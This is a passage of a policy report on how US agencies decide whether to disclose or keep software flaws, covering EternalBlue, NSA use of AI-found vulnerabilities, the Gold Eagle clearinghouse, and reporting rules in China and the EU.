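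Healey's estimate looks more plausible. At a disclosure rate of 90%, the agencies would have retained about three new flaws in 2023. If they add three to ten per year, and each lasts the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated, the stockpile would settle at about 20 to 70. This range excludes the exempt flaws, which could outnumber the rest.

The 2017 charter still appears to govern the process. A 2019 law, included in a 2026 copy of the US Code published by PolicyRisk, defines the process by reference to the charter. The law requires ODNI to give the congressional intelligence committees a classified count each year of the flaws submitted, disclosed and excluded. Under the official text on GovInfo, agencies must also report changes in how they decide which flaws to submit. The law does not tell agencies which flaws to disclose, so a president can rewrite the charter without asking Congress.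 Healey told Zero Day he could easily imagine the second Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, making secrecy the default.

### EternalBlue

The most damaging known case of keeping a flaw began before the charter and ended shortly before the charter was published. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It let an attacker run programs on another machine without a password or any action by the user. The NSA has not publicly confirmed its role, and much of what is known about how the agency handled the flaw comes from former employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in May 2017. They said the agency used the exploit for more than five years, and one described the intelligence it produced as "unreal". They also said officials debated whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should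 tell Microsoft.

The Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* reported that the group, which many people link to Russia, demanded 1 million bitcoin, then worth about $580 million, for the rest. Security experts urged the agency to warn the makers of the affected products. According to the Post, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

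On 12 May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded a ransom and spread by itself between computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the health service trusts in England, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June Russian military hackers released NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It destroyed data at companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Tom Bossert, the former White House homeland security adviser, put the damage at more than $10 billion.

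The NSA's defenders can point out that many WannaCry victims had not installed Microsoft's fix, which had been available for two months. NotPetya also stole passwords to spread, so it could reach patched machines, and not all of its damage was due to the NSA's exploit. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to install the fix, and the only people with the exploit would have been those who found the flaw themselves or worked it out from the patch.

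Suppose officials had foreseen a 10% chance of a loss on this scale, with $10 billion of harm. Under the simple model of a secret flaw, the expected cost would have been $1 billion, so five years of access would have had to be worth at least $200 million a year to justify keeping the flaw secret. An American board might have accepted less, because much of the harm fell on other countries.

Adversaries can also acquire the NSA's tools by watching it use them. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of related NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The group had probably copied them by observing an NSA attack. Even if a flaw is too hard for an adversary to find, the adversary can learn of it as soon as the NSA uses it.

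It is not publicly known whether the board ever reviewed EternalBlue. If the former employees' dates are right, the NSA started using it in about 2011 or 2012, when the process existed largely on paper. From 2014, a working process would have given the board several chances to reconsider the decision to keep the flaw, and the agency still had the exploit in 2016. EternalBlue is therefore strong evidence that keeping flaws is dangerous, but weaker evidence about how well the present rules work.

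### The argument over retention

Schneier on Security's *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA* argues that defence should come before spying, because a flaw left open in an enemy's computers also stays open at home. Other critics object to how the government decides, because the public has no representative on the board and the NSA, whose hackers have the most to gain from secrecy, runs the board's secretariat. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public cannot learn how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

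The board may also be unable to judge the risk. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge it, because other companies build their code into medical devices, banking machines and other equipment without telling them. If Microsoft does not know where its code is running, the board is unlikely to know either.

The agencies reply that they disclose most flaws and need to keep the rest. Admiral Mike Rogers, then head of the NSA, testified in 2014 that disclosure was the default for products used by the United States and its allies, according to OODA Loop. Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the charter, argued that retained flaws help against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted by the National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). A retained flaw may be the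 only way into the systems of a terrorist group or foreign spy service that encrypts its messages and avoids careless mistakes.

Two former intelligence employees, Dave Aitel of the NSA and Matt Tait of GCHQ, argued in 2016 that the process itself was misguided. Disclosing a flaw can expose old operations, because a target who learns of it can search stored records for signs of its use. They also doubted that fixing a few flaws made anyone much safer when so many others remained.

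Joyce's claim is plausible, and the former employees' description of EternalBlue supports it, but outsiders cannot check how often the intelligence had no other source. The high rate of disclosure is a poor answer to the critics, because agencies have little reason to keep flaws they have no use for. They most want to keep flaws that reliably give access to many important systems, and those flaws also do the most damage when others use them. An agency could therefore disclose 99 out of 100 flaws and still keep the most dangerous one.

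### How the rules apply to flaws found by AI

The charter was written for flaws found by people, but it clearly applies when an NSA analyst uses a licensed AI model to search a foreign-made router and finds a zero-day. A government agency has still discovered a flaw that the maker does not know of, so it must submit the flaw once it has confirmed that somebody could exploit it.

The licence might contain confidentiality terms. Outsiders cannot tell whether those terms would count as a partner agreement, because the list of exemptions is classified. The charter sets no deadline for checking a suspected flaw, so an agency could hold thousands of unconfirmed findings from a model and submit only the few it had tested.

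Suppose an AI developer tells the NSA about a flaw it has already reported to the software's maker. The charter treats anything the maker knows as publicly known, so the flaw falls outside the process. In one sense that is reasonable, since the board has nothing left to disclose. But the charter also does not stop the agency from using the flaw until people install the fix. In the FreeBSD example, the NSA could have spent the week breaking into foreign servers without asking the board. Other laws and internal rules govern whom it may spy on, but the VEP would not have required anyone to weigh the risk to other FreeBSD users.

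If the developer tells the NSA before it tells the maker, it is harder to tell whether the NSA must submit the flaw to the process. According to Zero Day, the process covers flaws discovered by the government, its contractors and foreign partners. A company that volunteers information doesn't belong to any of these groups unless it also works under a government contract. The normal reading would still be that the NSA should submit the flaw because it now knows of a zero-day, but a confidentiality agreement with the developer could remove that duty.

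Suppose CAISI tests a new model on a collection of widely used programs, and the model reports 300 serious flaws in a day. If CAISI's staff ran the model, the government discovered the flaws, and the Commerce Department should submit those it confirms. But if CAISI plans to send the flaws straight to the programs' makers, it could probably rely on the exemption for security research. The charter does not settle who counts as the discoverer if the developer's employees ran the model on the government's behalf, or whether the NSA may look through the results before CAISI sends them out.

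### Whether the board could handle the volume

The agencies disclosed 29 new flaws through the process in 2023, so 300 would be about ten years' worth at that rate. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects by early November 2026. If the agencies submitted that many in a year, they would submit about 20 per working day. With five business days to respond, each agency would have about 100 waiting for an answer at any time.

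The board itself might cope, because it only has to meet about flaws the agencies disagree about. A case can pass without a vote if the finder recommends disclosure and nobody objects, so 300 flaws might produce only three disputes. The greater burden would fall on each agency's staff, who have to understand a flaw before they can decide whether to object. If they run short of time, an agency that wants to keep a flaw might object to many disclosures as a precaution, or defenders might let a dangerous flaw be kept without examining it.

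Judging flaws separately is also a problem, because a flaw that looks harmless alone may complete a powerful exploit when combined with others. Mythos Preview combined up to four Linux flaws to take over a machine. Rapid7, a security company, proposes adding information about such combinations to vulnerability records, along with proof that an AI model has exploited a flaw. The board would need the same information to judge a flaw's danger or its intelligence value.

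The yearly review is too slow if AI shortens the life of secrets. At the RAND estimate's loss rate of 0.145 per year, about 13% of retained flaws would be lost before their first annual review. At a rate of 1 per year, most would be. The charter provides for an emergency review if the government learns that an adversary is using a flaw, but the government may learn this too late. Agencies could instead reconsider a retained flaw as soon as a new public model finds it.

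Faster decisions about disclosure would not guarantee faster repairs. In *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, Dudley and Burke (2026) used internal documents to show that Mythos had found flaws in Microsoft's products faster than the company could fix them. It identified hundreds, many of them critical, in more than a dozen products. An agency that disclosed 300 more at once would add to the backlog, so it would do better to send the most dangerous first.

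### Proposals for reform

Members of Congress tried to put the process into law in May 2017, days after WannaCry. Their bill, the PATCH Act, would have created a permanent review board chaired by the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department has a mainly defensive role. Congress did not pass it. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* later proposed a statute, designed by people with experience of reporting flaws, that would make coordinated disclosure the default. It would also make the weighing of interests less opaque and account for American organisations' growing ability to find flaws.

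A statute would prevent a president from quietly reversing the default. The main objection is that the technology changes within months, so a detailed law could be out of date before it took effect. Intelligence officials would also resist any rule that might force them to disclose a flaw during an operation. A short law could meet much of the main objection by setting the default, the membership of the board and the right of appeal, and leaving the deadlines to the agencies. But it would achieve little if the classified exemptions stayed as broad as they are.

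Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the expected flood of AI-found flaws requires changes to the process. Their view carries some weight because Daniel helped run the process and Healey defended it in 2016 as a good one. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for replacing fragmented disclosure with a coordinated effort by governments, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure, at home and abroad. Such an effort would help with repairs, but a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of a flaw before it is fixed.

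Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, has no public rule on who may delay telling a maker about a flaw. In *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, Schlangen (2026) proposes that Congress require the clearinghouse to record where each confirmed, nonpublic finding came from and to notify the maker immediately by default. An agency that wanted a delay for operational reasons would have to refer the flaw to the VEP.

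This would close part of the gap for flaws that companies share with the government, and it would spare the board from reviewing thousands of flaws that nobody wants to keep. Agencies might object that requesting a delay would reveal their interest in a flaw to the other participants, including private companies. A confidential referral would largely solve that. The proposal would not affect flaws that the product's maker already knows about, because there is no notification to delay, so an agency could still use them during the patch window. To prevent that, the charter would have to regulate the use of flaws as well as their disclosure.

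Agencies may resist all of these changes more strongly if secret flaws become scarce. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, suggests that faster discovery of flaws could leave agencies with fewer exploits. Each remaining exploit would then be harder to replace, so an agency would have more reason to keep it. But a flaw that stays secret for only a few months is worth less to an agency, which strengthens the case for telling the maker.

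## How agencies learn what the models have found

An agency that runs a frontier model itself can search any software its targets use, and it will know about some flaws before the software's makers do. Agencies can also learn of flaws through Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, or from AI developers who choose to warn them.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA had Mythos Preview within two weeks of its announcement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 19 April, cited two people who said the agency was using it, one of whom said other parts of the Defense Department were too. This was awkward for the department, which oversees the NSA and had moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk". The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The reported points of dispute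 did not include hacking foreign computers.

Two days later, Axios reported that Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, whose role is purely defensive, on what Mythos could do but had not given CISA access to the model. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that federal agencies' technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House in June on how to obtain and use it.

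According to Digital Today, Bloomberg reported on 30 April that the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's software. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* adds that the model's speed had impressed the agency. Bloomberg's sources did not say what the model had found or whether the NSA already knew of it. The purpose of the search is also unclear, as it could have served defence or spying.

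A flaw the NSA found in Microsoft's products might have stayed useful to the agency for months, judging by Microsoft's internal plans. The company was searching the same products with the same model, Mythos. Documents that Dudley and Burke obtained for ProPublica show that in April alone Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, which businesses and governments use to manage documents. Staff planned to repair the critical flaws first and turn to the important ones in August, so an important flaw found in April could stay open for four months. About 300 moderate flaws would wait longer.

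If the NSA found some of the same flaws in April, it had months to use them. Outsiders do not know whether it found any. Microsoft's engineers could give the model their source code, while the NSA may have had to work without it, which makes the search harder. The VEP would have been a weak check on the agency, since it does not cover flaws that the maker already knows about.

Moderate flaws can also be useful to spies, because attackers can chain them together. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that Microsoft might be underestimating that risk by fixing the worst flaws first.

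The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations". According to TechSpot's account of the article, half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency, guiding its use of the model and adapting the model to particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement said the model would help the NSA get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It remained unclear whether the agency had used Mythos in live operations or whether the engineers were helping with any, and "offensive" use could also mean building exploits for later. Semafor also carried the story but did not confirm it independently.

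### Senator Warner's statement

The NSA's defensive use of the model is better documented, mostly because of a remark that many people misunderstood. On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. A longer version of the remark on the blog Virtual Uncle shows Warner was arguing against relying on voluntary testing alone. He thanked God that the developer was Anthropic and worried about what would happen with "a less ethical CEO".

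After The Economist quoted Warner, people on social media claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied that it would be a mistake to take the quote literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as saying that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official had told Joshi that Warner misunderstood Rudd. The work was a test by the agency's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weak points.

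An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a similar account, published in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran the tests together through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos identified certain flaws within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

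The officials' version is easier to believe than Warner's, because finding a flaw within hours matches what Anthropic reported about FreeBSD, while taking over almost every classified system would go far beyond the published tests. But officials have a reason to play down weaknesses in their own networks. On either account, a commercial model quickly found flaws in some of the agencies' most sensitive systems. If any of those flaws were in ordinary commercial software, the test also gave the NSA a possible way into foreign networks.

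The day after Warner spoke, the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer, and parts of the NSA also lost access. One of Defense One's sources said some analysts received notice on a Friday. Another thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

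The official who spoke to Joshi said that the red teams no longer had Mythos at all, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. That is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites a Bloomberg report that some early users had kept Mythos Preview. The most likely explanation is that different NSA offices had different arrangements. The administration relaxed its order a few weeks later, but an agency that depends on a company's model can evidently lose access at short notice, even because of an order from its own government.

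The agencies may get such models earlier in the future. Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the same order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created the second channel. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, giving the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", "discovers and validates" them, and "coordinates and prioritizes remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches". Deconflicting scanning means keeping participants from searching the same code without knowing about each other. The White House opened the clearinghouse, Gold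 Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days late.

The Treasury manages the clearinghouse with CISA and the Defense Department. AI developers, software companies, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to take part. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. Gold Eagle also looks for flaws itself. In CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, a senior White House official said that closed models, including Mythos, would do some of the searching.

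According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, Gold Eagle's software collects AI-generated reports, and AI helps sort them, remove duplicates and rank the rest. Selected findings then go to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where finders, software makers and coordinators work out a fix and a publication date. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, built VINCE and has run it since 2020. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that Gold Eagle is meant to send validated findings to software makers, system operators and federal agencies.

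CISA has since moved to take over more of this work. CERT/CC notified users that the agency would open its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and accept reports only through it after 17 November.

The government has not published a rule on what the NSA may see. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists basic questions that the launch announcement left open, such as which companies would receive the findings and how long they would stay inside the programme. The NSA's formal role is also uncertain, because the key sentence of section 2(d) is ambiguous. The law firm Steptoe counts the NSA's director as a member of the clearinghouse, but K&L Gates thinks the Treasury only has to consult him.

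The NSA could also learn of submissions through the Defense Department, which sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center. K&L Gates points out that such an institute owes its sponsor full disclosure of its affairs. That duty does not necessarily require handing over every report, but the firm warns that it may conflict with the confidentiality companies expect. The NSA also has a good defensive reason to ask for the findings, because it protects classified networks that run the affected software. It therefore probably sees at least the serious ones, though this is an inference.

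How long the NSA would know of a flaw before it is patched depends on how long the report waits for an analyst. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who now runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, and that without more of them, reports could wait for weeks or even months. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* aims for the agency, the maker and the finder to publish at the same time, but officials can still read a report while the maker is working on a fix.

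Executive Order 14409 does not ban the use of submitted flaws for attack. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which would include the NSA's authority to spy abroad. The VEP may not apply either, because the software's maker will often know about a submitted flaw.

A store of unrepaired flaws would also attract foreign spies. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot". At the clearinghouse's launch, a senior official told The Record that administrators were still creating a system to share details of the flaws without leaking them (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The clearinghouse was already taking in reports.

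Gold Eagle may hold few flaws that agencies could not learn of elsewhere. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first and to use the clearinghouse only for those that need national coordination. Companies have also started rival projects, including Chainguard's Athena, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government had no need to step in and should instead restore CISA's staff and partnerships. An agency looking for new ways into foreign systems would probably get more from running Mythos on chosen targets than from reading what others submit.

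### Legal protection for companies that submit flaws

A company that reports a flaw to the government may be admitting that its own product or network is unsafe. The main law that protects it is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. If a company meets the Act's conditions, others cannot sue it for sharing the information, and the information is exempt from freedom of information requests. The Act also gives some protection against regulators and antitrust claims.

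Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, then revived it through short extensions with gaps between them. It was due to lapse again on 30 September 2026, but a temporary funding bill moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, has held up a longer renewal because he wants a provision on speech included, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

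The Act also restricts the government. Agencies may use information shared under it only to protect computer systems, to identify threats and vulnerabilities, and for a few other purposes such as preventing deaths or serious economic harm. Ordinary foreign espionage is not a permitted purpose. This is the clearest legal barrier to using a submitted flaw for spying, although an agency might argue that breaking into a hostile group's server helps to identify a threat.

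The barrier applies only if the submission counts as sharing under the Act. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. If the report doesn't count, the company loses its legal protection and the Act's limits on use don't bind the government. CISA's move to its own platform may reduce that doubt for reports sent directly to the agency.

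A cybersecurity lawyer warns in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that submitting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A White House official said at the launch that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the Act.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, doubts that the Act does much to encourage sharing. It points to the government's automatic system for exchanging signs of cyberattacks, which lost 65% of its participants after 2020 even though the Act was in force. By 2024 only 18 federal and 87 other participants remained. Legal protection alone did not keep participants in that system, though the comparison with Gold Eagle is imperfect. The older system sent out masses of technical data that many recipients found hard to use, while Gold Eagle is supposed to select the flaws that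 matter.

### Warnings from developers

Developers can also tell an agency directly. In April, Anthropic briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on the capabilities of Mythos Preview. SC Media reports that the company has also promised federal officials early access to its threat intelligence, and that the government expects it to join Gold Eagle. A briefing on a model's abilities helps officials prepare for attacks, and they can learn from threat intelligence who is attacking and how. Neither has to include details of unrepaired flaws, so both are much less useful for breaking into a system than a list of flaws would be.

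The order in which a developer tells people about an individual flaw matters a great deal. If Anthropic told an agency about a flaw on the day it told the software's maker, the agency could have nearly three months with the flaw under Anthropic's current 90-day deadline, and longer if users were slow to install the fix. The shorter deadlines planned for 2027 would reduce that advantage.

An agency could learn of flaws much earlier if a developer let it see findings that people had not yet checked. Claude has flagged several times as many possible flaws as Anthropic has reported. Many of the unreported ones may be false alarms or trivial, but an agency with enough analysts could pick out the useful ones before the affected software's makers knew about them.

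There can be good reasons to tell a government about a flaw first. No single maker could have fixed the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, and the two companies told a government first. The case for doing so is weaker for a flaw like the one in FreeBSD, which a handful of developers fixed within days. Telling an agency first would have left FreeBSD's users exposed for longer and given spies time to use the flaw.

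Developers could remove much of the suspicion by publishing when they reported each flaw to the software's maker and to any government. Anthropic's public record of the FreeBSD flaw already gives the first date. If secrecy prevented a company from naming an agency, the company could still publish the average delay between the two reports once the flaws were fixed.

### When one agency both repairs and exploits

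Companies that report flaws to the government are trusting an organisation that may want to exploit those flaws. When the NSA's defenders and spies disagree internally, outsiders cannot see which side wins. On his blog, Schneier on Security, Schneier has suggested splitting the agency into separate organisations for attack and defence.

The high disclosure rate that the NSA announced in 2015 does not resolve the conflict. A former White House official noted at the time that the agency had not said when it disclosed the flaws. He thought it reasonable to assume that the NSA had used many of them to gather intelligence before disclosing them, according to a report carried by Lincoln Daily News.

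Defenders of the combined agency reply that people who break into computers for a living are the best judges of which flaws are dangerous. The NSA also watches foreign hackers and can tell a software maker which flaws they are likely to use. It sometimes uses this knowledge for defence. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw instead of exploiting it, and OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports that many people praised the agency for a change of culture. But one well-publicised case is little evidence about the flaws it kept secret, and OODA Loop was itself sceptical.

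The argument for relying on the NSA's skill was stronger before 2026. Using Mythos, engineers with no security training have produced working exploits, and about 50 Microsoft employees found hundreds of serious flaws. A civilian agency with the same model and enough staff could do much of the checking that once required the NSA. The NSA's knowledge of what foreign governments are planning is harder to replace. CISA could therefore receive all the reports and ask the NSA about particular flaws, keeping a record of what it shared and when. This would slow some decisions, and CISA would first need to recover the staff and partnerships it has lost.

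There is no public evidence that the NSA or anyone else has exploited a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle. This is weak reassurance, because the clearinghouse opened in July 2026 and a careful intelligence operation might stay hidden for years. Even an attack that used a submitted flaw would not prove misuse, since the attacker could have found the flaw independently. An inspector with access to the records could compare the dates on which the NSA learned of each flaw with the dates of the agency's operations. Outside researchers could at most compare how often attackers exploit submitted flaws and similar unsubmitted ones before they are fixed, and they would need the government to publish the submission dates.

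## Reporting rules in China, the European Union and Britain

American companies can choose whether to report flaws to Gold Eagle. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government, while European Union law requires this only for flaws that attackers are already using. Britain has no comparable requirement, but GCHQ has published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it knows about or keep them secret.

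### China's 48-hour rule

China's internet regulator, police ministry and industry ministry jointly issued a regulation on software flaws in July 2021 that took effect that September. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) describe its requirements in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A company that does business in China must tell the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering a flaw in a product it makes or uses. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, lists the 48-hour deadline as current law.

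Before 2021 the government learned only of flaws that people chose to report. It missed those that companies found in their own products or heard about from outside researchers. Under the regulation, when a researcher privately warns a company about a flaw, as in coordinated disclosure, the company has 48 hours to report it to the ministry.

In the best-known penalty, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. Alibaba staff had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, and the suspension was apparently imposed because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry directly and promptly. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) notes that the legal basis for the suspension is unclear. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the ministry seems to expect companies to report flaws in other people's software too.

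The industry ministry is a regulator, but the rules require it to share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national team for responding to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC runs a database that gives its technology partners early notice of flaws so they can build protection into their products. According to Cary and Del Rosso, these partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. Cary told The Record that an American equivalent would be to make every company report its flaws to CISA and have the CIA and the NSA work with CISA on the database.

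The security ministry also runs its own flaw database, which had 151 Chinese security companies as members in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the requirements for all members and got a minimum of 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. By comparison, Healey estimated the NSA's whole stockpile at dozens. But the Chinese figure is a sum of quotas, and outsiders cannot check how many flaws the companies actually submit or how many would be useful for spying. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* reports that the ministry also rewards contributors with money, honorary titles and better access to government contracts.

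Hacking contests are another source of flaws. In 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese experts from travelling to foreign contests, where they had been winning large prizes for demonstrating new flaws. Leaked chat records from i-Soon, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days that contestants had found at the Tianfu Cup, China's own contest. A researcher who studied the records told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

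### Whether the rule has helped Chinese hackers

In 2022 Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days and called this a likely result of the 2021 regulation. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took the report as a sign that fears of Chinese stockpiling had probably come true.

That is weak evidence. Cary and Del Rosso warn that less than a year of data does not make a trend. The number of detected zero-days also rises when defenders get better at spotting them, or when hackers find or buy more flaws themselves. The evidence would be much stronger if Chinese hackers were known to have used a flaw after a company reported it to the ministry and before it was fixed. Cary and Del Rosso show who can see the reports, but they do not document such a case.

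Older evidence about the security ministry's own database is more specific. The database usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, and *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2017) examined the exceptions. Its statistics suggested that the ministry held back some serious flaws while its hackers used them. The database's monthly reports now end in November 2017, the month the analysis appeared, because the ministry deleted the historical data from its website. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states flatly that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

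There are also signs that the reports do not reach the people who could fix the flaws. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the industry ministry had been passing its reports on to the makers, many of the reported flaws should have appeared in the database once the makers released fixes. One foreign company that complied with the regulation told Cary and Del Rosso that it got no reports about flaws others had found in its products, and that it was hearing about fewer flaws from China than before. This is the account of one unnamed company, and Chinese researchers may have become more cautious about reporting anything.

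The regulation could also help defenders. Security firms that saw the reports could write rules to detect an attack before a fix was ready, although Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that these firms have access. The two researchers doubt that collecting flaws does much for a government's defence, because makers in 2018 and 2019 took only about nine days to fix a reported flaw. That argument is weaker now that AI has created long queues for repair, but a longer queue also gives attackers more time. Given the security ministry's past conduct and its access to the reports, some of them have probably helped Chinese hackers, though nobody outside China can say how many.

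An AI developer in China clearly falls under the regulation if its model finds a flaw in software that the company makes or uses. The ministry has already punished Alibaba, which also develops AI models, for a late report. A foreign developer with no business in China has no such duty, but the company it warns may have one. If Anthropic reported a flaw to an American software maker that sells in China, for example, the maker would have 48 hours to tell the ministry, on a plain reading of the regulation.

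The same applies to flaws that Microsoft finds in its own products with Mythos, such as the SharePoint flaws that its staff planned to leave unfixed until August. If the company reported them as the regulation requires, the Chinese government could have known about them for about four months before the fixes. How fully foreign companies comply is unclear. Cary and Del Rosso found only a handful of foreign companies on a list of those that submit flaws in their own industrial products. Still, the Chinese government could learn about flaws that Mythos finds even if the model is kept out of China.

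### The European duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report far fewer flaws. *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (European Union, 2024) requires the maker of a product to report a flaw only when it learns that a malicious actor has exploited it. The maker has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to describe the flaw, the exploit and any remedy in general terms. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, including whatever it knows about the attacker.

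The reports go through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team, usually in the country where the maker has its main European base. That team then forwards them to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

The EU reporting duty took effect on schedule on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms, with the deadlines set in the 2024 law. Three days later, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that ENISA's reporting platform was running.

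In October 2023, while the law was still a proposal, security experts had asked the EU to reconsider it. Their open letter, R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), went to the European Commission, the Spanish government and the European Parliament. Computer Weekly reported their main objections. They argued that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves, who had already robbed "some of the best protected entities in the world". Leaving out the technical details would not help much, because a skilled person who knows that a flaw exists can often reconstruct it. The experts also feared that governments would use the reports for spying, since the proposal did not restrict offensive use and almost no member state had transparent oversight.

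AI has strengthened the point about reconstruction, as Calif's FreeBSD exploit showed. In that case, however, Claude could study the published fix, and an early warning contains much less information.

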